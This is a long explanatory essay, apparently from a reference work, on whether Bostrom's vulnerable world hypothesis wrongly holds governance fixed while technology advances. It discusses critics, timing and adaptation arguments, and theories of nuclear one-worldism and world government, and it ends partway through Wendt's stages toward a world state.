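# Does the vulnerable world hypothesis wrongly hold governance fixed while technology advances?

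## What is the semi-anarchic default condition?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that technological progress will at some point give people the means to wreck civilization, and that a world as loosely policed and governed as the present one would then almost certainly be ruined. Earlier writers had touched on the idea, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) named it, defined it and analyzed it in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He calls this loosely governed world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has police, courts and treaties, but it cannot stop every determined individual or hold every state to an agreement it wants to break.

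### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back. He admits that the metaphor is crude, since inventors often have some idea of what they will find, some inventions lead to others, and many people are inventing at once. He also defines "technology" very broadly, to include institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines.

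Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues off the idea without spreading it. If he had persuaded President Roosevelt to shut down civilian physics, the banned physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed right. Foreign scientists would have discovered the method independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have found the will to confiscate glass and batteries, with severe penalties and constant searches, but some people would still have kept hidden supplies. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario.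 In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

A fact of physics saved the real world from this "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom does give institutions some credit for what came afterwards, since he thinks treaties and efforts against proliferation are part of the reason that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

### The hypothesis and its escape clause

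According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition.

A world in the semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping forbidden acts before anyone carries them out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on their territory to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, capacity for global governance is limited. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states or protects what they share, especially where vital security interests are involved. Third, actors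 have diverse motives. Many want money, power, status or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, remarks that the policing and governance features describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks. Bostrom says that anarchy in his sense is a matter of degree. He also distinguishes it from "international anarchy", the international relations term for the absence of any authority above states. His version also includes disorder within states. For example, well-run countries try to prevent murder but don't always succeed, and societies can tolerate that failure only while each murderer can kill only a few people.

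The number of people in the apocalyptic residual can also change. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule and ideology create many of them, so policy can increase or reduce their number. His evidence is thin, since his central case comes from a science-fiction novel, but the general point seems right. If so, none of the three features is fixed.

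Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. With today's population, 15 percent is roughly 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at something like human extinction, but he chose a lower one because he wanted to know when staying in the default condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. People who distrust surveillance or prize national sovereignty might well drop their objections to avoid outcomes much less severe than extinction.

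### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types of civilizational vulnerability. In Type-1, which he illustrates with "easy nukes," destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The harder an attack is to carry out, the more destructive it must be to devastate civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilization probably would not last more than a few years. Type-1 exposes a gap in preventive policing, because punishment does not deter people who accept their own ruin. Global governance also matters if even one state refuses to police its own territory.

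Type-2a concerns powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which removed much of the incentive to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, mutual fear could have turned a crisis into war. Bostrom also classes a race to build machine superintelligence as Type-2a, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. These vulnerabilities reflect a gap in global governance, and stronger domestic control could even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars depended heavily on states that were good at taxing and conscripting.

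In Type-2b, a great many people, none of them powerful and hardly any of them malicious, each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. This would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming. The gap in global governance matters here too, because each state is tempted to leave the restraint to others. Near-perfect policing is usually unnecessary, because emissions build up slowly and a government can penalize polluters after the fact.

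A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk of accidental catastrophe. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" case, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this risk negligible, but their analysis could be flawed, as American scientists' analysis was in the 1954 Castle Bravo test. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom reserves this type for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead, so neither governance gap is the direct cause. Governance could still matter indirectly, by holding back less careful developers while a cautious one checks the calculations.

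### Closing a vulnerability, or living with it

A vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the dangerous capability. It ends when protective technology makes the damage reasonably cheap to prevent, or when technology regresses so far that the capability is lost. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

The order of discovery therefore matters. Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, points out that a ball's color depends on which balls were drawn before it. If a defense against nuclear explosions had come before an easily made nuclear bomb, the bomb would not have created a vulnerability. Nielsen similarly observes that fire is much less dangerous to a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. Firefighters and building laws are institutions, so institutions help determine which inventions are black balls. This fits poorly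 with any picture in which each ball's color is fixed before it is drawn.

Stabilizing a vulnerability, unlike closing it, leaves the capability in place, and there may be no technical defense against it. But the world's default condition has changed enough that catastrophe does not follow. Bostrom considers four ways to achieve this.

One response is to restrict technological development. Bostrom thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would be a catastrophe in its own right, but he favors slowing particular dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. Another response is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require. The number could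 be one, a hundred, or many thousands, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group reduces it by only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possible numbers span three to six orders of magnitude, the reduction would make the difference in roughly 5 to 10 percent of cases.

The two routes Bostrom takes most seriously are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. For the first, he sketches continuous monitoring of every citizen. The second need not be a world government. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe allow for a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states, so long as the world can act as a single decision-maker on important matters. Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilize the world requires both policing and governance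 of this kind. He thinks more modest steps, such as vetting the staff of certain biological laboratories, would protect against some dangers, perhaps temporarily.

### What "in time" means

Whether institutions can stabilize anything depends on two intervals that begin when a danger becomes visible. Response lag lasts until effective protection is in place, and warning time lasts until protection is needed. Institutions adapt in time if the lag is no longer than the warning time. A law that nobody can enforce does not end the lag. Warning time can be zero or negative, a possibility Bostrom raises for dangers that people can plausibly deny or that officials cannot safely explain in public.

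The date at which protection is "needed" depends on what it is supposed to prevent, and people who disagree about the historical record often have different dates in mind. Three levels are worth keeping apart:

- Before any harm: protection works before the danger has hurt anyone.
- Before large harm: there have been incidents, but protection arrives ahead of a disaster such as the loss of a city.
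- Before civilization-scale harm: protection arrives before losses reach Bostrom's threshold, whatever has happened on the way.

Nuclear weapons show how much the verdicts can differ between levels. Controls came too late to prevent the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so they failed at the two stricter levels. At the level of civilization, the world has so far avoided catastrophe, though scholars still argue about how much of that was luck.

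The hypothesis concerns only civilization-scale harm. A society could respond too late to every ordinary disaster, learn from each one, and never come near losing 15 percent of humanity. But it can learn this way only if dangers start small. If a pathogen kills billions on its first release, the three levels become one, and there is no earlier, smaller disaster to learn from.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen doubts that anyone could test it in the usual way. He notes that even a cheap doomsday device would not prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable. He takes the hypothesis to be about which combinations of technologies people are likely to pass through, given the choices they make about governance.

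Critics object to those choices. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) fault a school of existential risk research that includes Bostrom's work. They say it often treats hazards as the apolitical product of nearly autonomous technological progress, and they criticise its pessimism about political change. Applied to the vulnerable world hypothesis, this criticism becomes the static-baseline objection.

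According to this objection, Bostrom wrongly holds policing, treaties and norms roughly fixed at today's levels while technology advances for decades. Institutions change in response to new dangers, so a technology that would devastate a world governed like today's might not devastate the world that invents it.

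## Does the hypothesis really hold governance fixed, and would it matter?

No single author states the static-baseline objection in full. Several critics argue for parts of it, and at its strongest the whole runs like this:

1. Suppose that some future technology would almost certainly devastate a world in the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. This gives people reason to expect devastation, or to build drastic safeguards now, only if the world is likely to stay in that condition long enough for the technology to do its damage.
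3. Policing, treaties and norms respond to danger. The more destructive technology becomes, the more willing people are to control it, and new technology often makes control easier.
4. These responses usually take effect before losses reach the scale of civilizational devastation.
5. So governance will probably have changed enough to prevent devastation by the time the technology could cause it.
6. Therefore the supposition, even if it is true, gives people little reason to expect devastation or to build drastic safeguards now.

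The objection is to what people infer from the vulnerable world hypothesis, not to the hypothesis itself. It depends mostly on timing. Institutions clearly change, but the objection succeeds only if they change in a protective direction and soon enough. Someone could agree that governments react to every new weapon and still think they react ten years late.

### What the critics say

Cremer and Kemp come closest to making the general charge. In *Democratising Risk*, they complain that existential risk researchers seldom ask what drives people to create risks in the first place. Some researchers treat technological progress as close to unstoppable. Others say, more cautiously, that military and economic competition will lead somebody to build any technology with a large strategic payoff. Cremer and Kemp think the two views have the same practical result, because both groups dismiss the option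 of stopping a technology.

They answer with two historical examples. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then banned hostile uses of weather modification and seems to have curtailed research in the field. The second example is the steam engine, whose adoption depended partly on politics and economics. Early coal-fired engines were less reliable and less efficient than water mills, but factory owners could put them in cities, where there were plenty of desperate workers.

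These examples show politics shaping technology. The static-baseline objection also requires dangerous technology to produce better institutions. Cremer and Kemp describe institutions reacting quickly to danger, but they mostly disapprove of the reactions. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nuclear weapons led it to expand official secrecy and give one person the power to launch, which Cremer and Kemp think made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They have more faith in democratic decision-making, and cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. So they would agree that governance changes, but doubt that it improves by itself.

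Their charge of determinism fits Bostrom less well than it may fit others. They report that he considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue certain technologies, but Bostrom uses those words about stopping all technological development everywhere. He wants people to avoid several specific lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also argues, without assuming determinism, that even if every possible technology were bound to arrive eventually, the timing and order of their arrival would still matter.

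Maxwell Tabarrok's 2022 essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, is mainly about defensive inventions. He assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote and concludes that faster invention on a broader front makes the world safer. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball, which represents a dangerous technology, and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has an even chance of coming out first. If they draw five at a time, the two may come out together, and the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the danger rises to about 72 percent. Faster drawing also shortens the wait when the antidote comes second.

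One reader of the essay objected that discovering a technology is different from deploying it. A dangerous technology may need to be used only once, in one place, while a protective one may have to work everywhere all the time. This seems right, and it matters for any argument about adaptation because the response lag continues after the protective technology is invented, until enough people have it.

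Tabarrok says little about institutions adapting. He remarks that open societies adapt quickly to new problems, but he gives no cases, and his account of governments suggests the opposite. He notes that few countries have a national carbon tax and that most spend billions subsidizing cars and fossil fuels, although they have the power to do better. He blames the incentives of politicians, voters and interest groups. If he is right, a frightening new technology might leave those incentives mostly unchanged, and governments would respond badly to it too. He expects adaptation to come from researchers, firms and philanthropists.

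The economist Robin Hanson raises different doubts in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post. He says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also thinks Bostrom looks harder for overlooked benefits of stronger governance than for overlooked drawbacks. Lawyers warn that bad cases make bad law, and Hanson suspects that policy built around unlikely extremes would go wrong in a similar way, since some extreme scenarios are reasons for less governance and others for more. These objections don't imply that institutions will keep up with technology. Hanson worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing policymakers' response to such scenarios about nanotechnology.

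So none of these critics defends the claim about timing that the objection depends on, and Tabarrok and Hanson both give reasons to doubt it.

### Definition, forecast, or premise for policy

Bostrom uses the default condition in three ways, and the objection does better against some of them than others.

Bostrom deliberately holds governance fixed in the hypothesis itself, and this is not an error. The default condition is part of the definition, so the hypothesis describes what some technology would do to a world whose governance stayed weak. It doesn't predict that governance will stay weak, just as a crash test at a set speed doesn't predict that drivers won't brake. When Bostrom discusses remedies, he says that devastation is extremely likely if technology keeps developing and the default condition persists, and he adds that the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed.

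Nielsen proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the main rival to Bostrom's hypothesis and roughly its converse. On this view, people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make civilization's end nearly inevitable, even if humanity stays in the default condition. The two hypotheses differ on what technology makes possible, but neither specifies how long governance will stay weak. A person could therefore believe Bostrom's and still expect civilization to survive.

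Bostrom counts institutional designs as technology. If technological development continues, people will presumably keep inventing better institutions as well as better weapons, so it may seem odd to hold only the institutions fixed. Tabarrok relies on this when he suggests that a world that discovered every possible technology at once, including ideas about coordination, would be safe. But people can design an institution without setting it up. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, and most of the scientists who had built the bomb favored proposals like it, but nobody put it into effect. It therefore makes sense to ask what happens if people design better institutions but don't set them up.

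The default condition can also be part of a forecast, namely that weak governance will last. Bostrom makes no such forecast outright, and several passages in his paper allow governance to move a long way:

- Society might drift toward total transparency without any great shock. Monitoring keeps getting cheaper, and people find it convenient. Companies want it for advertising and pricing, the public wants it to stop outrages such as child abuse, and authoritarian governments want it to suppress opponents.
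- A clearly visible danger could scare states into a crash program of universal surveillance. After easily made bombs had ruined a few great cities, he thinks, most people would probably support one.
- There may be a "secular trend" toward civilization becoming more capable of handling black balls. He mentions this only as something a person might believe, and as a reason to delay the riskiest inventions if they do.
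- States' ability to monitor their citizens is growing, and he sees a much faster and more robust trend there than in global governance.

Bostrom considers a version of the static-baseline objection. Perhaps the world has failed to remove the risk of nuclear war because the risk was never great enough, and a greater one would have produced the political will. He calls this "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilization. A more dangerous technology might strengthen the will to act, but it might also give states stronger reasons to use it or to cheat on any agreement. Even willing states need time to explain why an arrangement is needed, answer objections, negotiate the details and set up ways to implement it. By the time one reluctant country has agreed, another may have changed its mind.

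The claim that Bostrom holds governance fixed misdescribes what he expects. He expects governance to change unevenly, with policing well ahead of cooperation between states, and he thinks it may well change too slowly. Critics can dispute that forecast, but it is much more modest than the one the objection attributes to him. It is also harder to refute, because examples of institutions changing count against it only if they changed in time.

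Finally, the objection is strongest when the default condition is used as a premise for policy. Bostrom presents the hypothesis as a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, though he leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it. An earlier version of *Democratising Risk* warns against treating his paper as just a thought experiment. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, with policy implications at the top, and promoted the same ideas in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views.

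Bostrom seems to recognize that a definition cannot support a recommendation to act early. He concedes that someone could accept the hypothesis without favoring these measures now, if the world could take them later, once a vulnerability came into view. He argues for starting sooner because preparing a response can take longer than the warning allows. A reliable worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support, whereas a blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon and leave the authorities hours or days to react. The strength of this argument depends on how often the response would take too long, and the hypothesis includes no estimate of that.

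### Adaptation or exit?

Suppose institutions adapt, and a technology that would have wrecked today's world does little harm. One could say that this refutes the hypothesis, or that the world had left the default condition, as the escape clause allows, and the hypothesis was right all along. If the second description is always available, institutional adaptation can never count against the hypothesis.

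Let *g* be the strength of governance, and let *g*\* be the level at which a world has "sufficiently" left the default condition. The hypothesis then says that people will eventually attain some technology that makes devastation extremely likely at every *g* below *g*\*. What the hypothesis claims therefore depends on how one sets *g*\*.

One option is to set the threshold for leaving the default condition in advance, using Bostrom's own description of that condition. The world would then count as having left once it had closed the gap in preventive policing, the gap in global governance, or both, depending on the danger. This makes the hypothesis a bold claim, because it implies that even a world with far better policing and far stronger treaties than today's would almost certainly be devastated if it fell short of the threshold. If improvements short of the threshold could cut the chance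 of devastation from a given technology to one in three, that technology would not support the hypothesis. If they could do so for every technology, the hypothesis would be false.

The other option is to define *g*\* as whatever level of governance turns out to prevent devastation. Then no successful adaptation can count against the hypothesis, but it becomes a much weaker claim, that some future technology will lead to disaster unless people provide better governance than the world has by default. Few critics would deny that this could be true, and it leaves open whether the improvement required is drastic or routine.

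Bostrom's wording supports both options. In his informal statement, he says that civilization will almost certainly be destroyed without "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented" policing or global governance, so he specifies in advance that the change must be large. In the formal version he writes only "sufficiently", and elsewhere he says that what has to change depends on the particular vulnerability. The informal version is more useful for this debate because evidence could count against it. It is false if familiar kinds of institutions, improved at a familiar pace, would be enough against every future technology.

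Three cases show how much depends on the kind of institution that adapts.

Suppose somebody publishes an easy recipe for a pathogen that could kill billions, and health agencies make and distribute a vaccine before the disease spreads far. The police still cannot stop every determined individual, states are no better at keeping agreements, and people have the same motives as before. The world has survived without leaving the default condition in any of its three respects. Bostrom could say that a protective technology closed the vulnerability, but a vaccine protects nobody until agencies buy it, factories produce it and people trust it enough to take it. That depends on public health institutions, which Bostrom's three features leave out. If those institutions could be relied on to do this, the recipe never made devastation extremely likely, so it was not a black ball. This would remove one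 candidate without refuting the hypothesis, which says only that some set of capabilities will be fatal at some point. Removing many candidates would make the hypothesis less plausible.

Nielsen similarly argues that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, so the laws of physics alone do not determine which recipes are ruinous. How quickly a country can vaccinate could matter in the same way.

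Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are harder to classify. These industrial chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and states phased them out under the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom counts as a success. He also notes that CFCs are potent greenhouse gases and imagines a world in which industry needed them on a far larger scale and the damage to the climate came late and all at once. If a similar treaty had saved that world, it would still be in the default condition in general, because one good treaty is not a reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake. But it would have left that condition with respect to CFCs, since Bostrom allows a world to be stabilized against one vulnerability at a time. If a single treaty is enough, then a world can leave the default condition through modest steps that have precedents, and the informal version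 of the hypothesis looks too strong. Bostrom's best answer is probably that the real CFCs never threatened civilization and giving them up did not endanger any state's security, so the success is weak evidence about harder cases.

Universal surveillance is the clearest of the three exits. If every government could watch everyone and intercept any attack in preparation, the world's capacity for preventive policing would no longer be limited. Bostrom says this would be true even if governments built the system and kept it mostly switched off, because the definition concerns capacity. It would also be true if nobody had built the system with black balls in mind. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1 percent of world GDP, so drifting into such a system is at least conceivable. The hypothesis could then be true but no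 longer a cause for alarm about attacks by individuals, although states could still attack one another.

Whether adaptation counts against the hypothesis or falls under its escape clause therefore depends on the kind of adaptation. Better policing and stronger global governance count as exits in Bostrom's sense if they go far enough. Better hospitals, building codes or vaccine programs do not, so when they avert a catastrophe they are evidence against the hypothesis. The distinction doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know how worried to be, since either kind of adaptation prevents the disaster.

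### Is surveillance necessary by definition?

Tabarrok and some of his readers argued over a similar problem with definitions. He wrote that a bioterrorist threat has several possible remedies besides surveillance, including cheap vaccines, protective equipment and genetic improvements to the immune system. One reader replied that this misses Bostrom's point. In the reader's view, a black ball devastates civilization by default, so anyone who calls a technology a black ball has already assumed that protective equipment will not be enough. If very many people can also get the technology, something like mass surveillance is needed to stop them before they use it. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against such a threat, unless one trivially defines a Type-1 vulnerability so that it is.

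Both are partly right. Bostrom's definition of Type-1 does not mention surveillance, but it does imply, as the reader says, that the defenses a world in the default condition would have ready are inadequate. That does not make watching everybody the only remedy. If civilization survived for another year, a better defense might arrive by then and close the vulnerability.

Bostrom reaches surveillance by eliminating the alternatives. Secrecy, restrictions on materials, deterrence and efforts to change people's motives would all fail against the easy bomb, for example. This argument works for the worst cases, but it cannot show that such cases exist. When Bostrom says that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance, he means that it would need a general capacity to deal with every black ball of this type, including those for which nothing else works. For those dangers, the conclusion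 is close to true by stipulation, so anyone applying it to a particular technology has to show that nothing else would work against that technology.

Tabarrok also makes Bostrom's claim sound more absolute than it is. He quotes Bostrom as saying it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. In the same sentence, Bostrom adds in parentheses that other mechanisms would do if they prevented malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. The standard is still extremely demanding, but a state could in principle meet it without such machinery.

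Tabarrok also relies on a convenient definition. When another reader doubted that having an antidote makes the world safe, Tabarrok suggested defining an antidote as a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if both were drawn together. A virus that costs $5 per infection, he said, might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. This makes his premise true by definition, but it doesn't settle whether every dangerous technology has such an antidote, just as Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether any technology is a black ball.

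### Two separate chances

Much of the confusion goes away if one splits the risk in two. Over any given period,

chance of devastation ≈ chance of drawing a black ball × chance of not stabilizing in time, given that one has been drawn.

The equality is approximate because a black ball makes devastation extremely likely in the default condition, but not certain. Success includes both stabilization and a technical defense that closes the vulnerability soon enough. The static-baseline objection concerns only the second probability, so it could be entirely correct even if the urn were full of black balls.

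The same view of technology is compatible with very different risks of devastation, depending on how likely institutions are to adapt in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of drawing one black ball this century is 20 percent. If institutions fail to adapt in time 95 percent of the time, the risk of devastation is 19 percent. If they fail half the time, it is 10 percent, and if they fail one time in ten, it is 2 percent.

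This affects Bostrom's policy argument. He writes that the strength of the reason for building surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That is right only if everything else stays the same. The reason also weakens in proportion to the chance that the world would have stabilized in time anyway, because early safeguards help only where late ones would have failed. If late ones would work nine times in ten, the case for early ones is a tenth as strong as it would be if late ones never worked. It may still be strong, given what is at stake. In discussing timing, Bostrom in effect argues that the chance of failure is high, but he does not estimate it.

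Critics who seem to share a complaint disagree with Bostrom about different things. Hanson's doubt about small groups concerns the chance of drawing a black ball. *Democratising Risk* also addresses that chance when it suggests that societies could ban or delay dangerous technologies, since a successful ban keeps the ball in the urn. Tabarrok's antidotes reduce the chance of a black ball if they come before the danger, and the chance of failing to cope if they come shortly after it. None of these arguments depends on institutions getting better at responding to dangers that have already appeared.

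The formula also shows two ways the objection could be overstated. First, there may be several black balls. If the world has a 90% chance of coping with each one, and the cases are independent, its chance of coping with seven is slightly less than half. A record of adapting that would be admirable for ordinary dangers might therefore not be good enough. But the cases need not be independent, since a lasting improvement made for one danger, such as a trusted inspection agency, could help with the next.

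Second, the chance of failure probably varies greatly with the kind of danger. Societies have had most practice with dangers that grew slowly or did limited damage at first, so their success rate with those is a poor guide to how they would handle a weapon that anyone can copy within a week. The technology may also change the institutions that have to deal with it. Bostrom thinks better surveillance might make arms-reduction treaties easier to verify, which would help states stabilize their relations. He finds it equally plausible that stronger control at home would, on balance, make conflict between states more dangerous.

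## Why might political institutions change as weapons and technologies do?

The static-baseline objection requires a reason to expect institutions to improve as technology grows more dangerous. Several international relations scholars offer one. They think the means of violence help determine how large a state must be to protect its people and how much independence it can safely keep. On this view, if weapons become far more destructive, we should not expect the old political order to last. Some of these scholars say only that people will need a new order to survive. Others predict that people will get one, and only that prediction supports the objection.

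### From billiard balls to eggs

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes justified the state by arguing that even a weak person can kill a strong one, so everyone is safer under a common power that keeps the peace. He did not apply this reasoning to states, which were much harder to kill. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024) argues that nuclear weapons removed this difference by making states easy to destroy too.

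In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) lays out Deudney's theory. As weapons become more destructive, rough equals lose more by fighting, so they gain by organizing their security together. When one side gets the new weapons first, it can more easily take over weaker neighbors, as European states did with gunpowder and artillery. Either way, the political unit that can protect its members grows. Ballistic missiles can cross any frontier, and nuclear weapons can destroy a whole state in a single attack, so no state can now protect its people by itself. States therefore have the same reason as Hobbes's individuals to accept a common restraint.

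Deudney calls this family of views "nuclear one-worldism". It dominated debate about the bomb from 1945 until about 1960, when many people expected a nuclear war soon unless the world reorganized itself. Most of its early advocates wanted a world state. John Herz argued in 1957 that the territorial state would eventually give way because it could no longer protect the people inside it. A decade earlier, James Burnham thought the only possible outcomes were either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly of nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then set up a world government. Hans Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt the kind of loyalty to the world that they feel to their nations.

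Almost eighty years after Burnham wrote, neither of the outcomes he described has happened. Anarchy has lasted longer than he thought it could, and no world state has formed, even though he and many others felt keenly that one was needed.

### Why a need does not create an institution

Wendt gives two reasons why destructive weapons would not be enough to bring about a world state. The first, which he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is that states, unlike individuals, can rely on deterrence instead. A nuclear power that attacks another cannot expect to survive, so mutual fear may keep the peace well enough for governments to prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. The second is a collective action problem. Hobbes was explaining why people should obey an existing state, but before a state exists, each party has to disarm without knowing whether the others will, and nobody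 can enforce the bargain.

More destructive weapons can make this second problem worse. They make an agreement more valuable, but they also increase the damage a single cheat could do. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, describes how this worked against the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 percent guarantee against Soviet cheating was not good enough. Craig adds that no powerful supranational body for arms control has appeared since. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, likewise finds that the liberal international order has left the threat of nuclear war unaddressed and has prioritized maintaining the nuclear order.

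According to Wendt, Deudney claims only that integration is probable. He does not predict that states will do what their security requires. Deudney also rejects a world state, because a government strong enough to disarm everyone could become an inescapable tyranny. Early advocates of world government proposed many checks and balances against this, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

Deudney's alternative is a union of states, rather than one larger state, in which nobody, including the union itself, may have deployed nuclear weapons. Members would dismantle their warheads and keep only the means to rebuild them, at hardened sites that they would all monitor. This would "lengthen the fuse", because a state that decided to use nuclear weapons would first have to rebuild them. States would also open their weapons laboratories, conduct any tests jointly, and require more than one authority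 to approve any use. Members could withdraw from the union.

Craig doubts that the union would work, because he thinks it would amount to a Pax Americana, run by the United States, and that illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to join. His own solution is a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons, but he concedes that states will not accept a world state dominated by any one of them. Deudney and Craig agree that nuclear weapons and anarchy are incompatible in the long run, but each gives good reasons why the other's remedy might never exist.

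The design also suits nuclear weapons better than some other dangers. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. Deudney estimates that the world's whole stock would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. A union could therefore control the material without watching everyone who might want it. This approach would not work for a pathogen that people can grow, or for the glass and batteries of Bostrom's easy bomb.

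### Change in which direction?

When technology changes institutions, the change may not protect anyone. States that built nuclear weapons adapted mainly by organizing themselves to use them, and Deudney thinks the arsenals made these states more secretive, more despotic and less accountable to voters.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, uses the term "co-production" for the more general idea that people make their technologies and their social order together. Existing laws, interests and beliefs affect what people try to invent and what they count as knowledge, and the results then alter those laws, interests and beliefs. On this view, it is a mistake to imagine technology advancing while society otherwise stays the same, or to imagine, as many defenders of adaptation do, that a dangerous technology arrives from outside society and institutions then react to it.

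Military research may have helped to produce an argument against nuclear weapons. The American military paid for much of the Cold War's research into the Earth sciences, partly to track radioactive fallout and to learn how to fight in new environments. Deudney recounts how scientists combined this research with studies of volcanoes and other planets, and found that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. This "nuclear winter" meant that a large nuclear attack might be suicidal even if nobody retaliated. Deudney believes that one-worldist ideas, strengthened by such findings, guided Mikhail Gorbachev's disarmament diplomacy in the 1980s. But this took about forty years, and it depended on an unusual Soviet leader and an American president who happened to share his dislike of nuclear weapons.

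Co-production therefore undermines the assumption that governance stays fixed as technology advances, but it does not support the prediction that institutions will improve. It contains no mechanism that would favor protective changes over harmful ones or make protective changes arrive in time.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt supplies a direction by making two additions to Deudney's theory. He thinks anarchy itself helps to produce new weapons, whereas Deudney treats them as coming from outside the system of states. A state that cannot trust its neighbors has to arm, a technological lead may win a war, and states that fall behind must imitate the leader or risk destruction. Over time, anarchy therefore tends to make war more destructive and so to undermine itself.

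His other addition is the desire for recognition, an idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. To recognize people is to treat them as having a standing of their own, so that one may not simply kill or ignore them. Wendt thinks individuals and groups want this about as much as they want safety, and sometimes die for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because people denied recognition eventually resist, and holding them down takes a lot of resources. It also fails to satisfy those on top, since respect means little to them from people they hold in contempt. When two parties recognize each other as equals, they begin to form a common identity, which the purely military theory leaves out.

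Wendt describes five stages, each of which breaks down for a reason that points to the next:

1. In a system of states, no state accepts another's right to exist. Stronger states conquer weaker ones, while equals wear each other out until they agree to coexist.
2. In a society of states, governments respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Better weapons make these wars more costly, and citizens grow less willing to die in them.
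3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help a victim if one state turns aggressive.
4. Under collective security, all members defend each other, but any member can leave and rearm.
5. A world state has a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, so members can no longer opt out.

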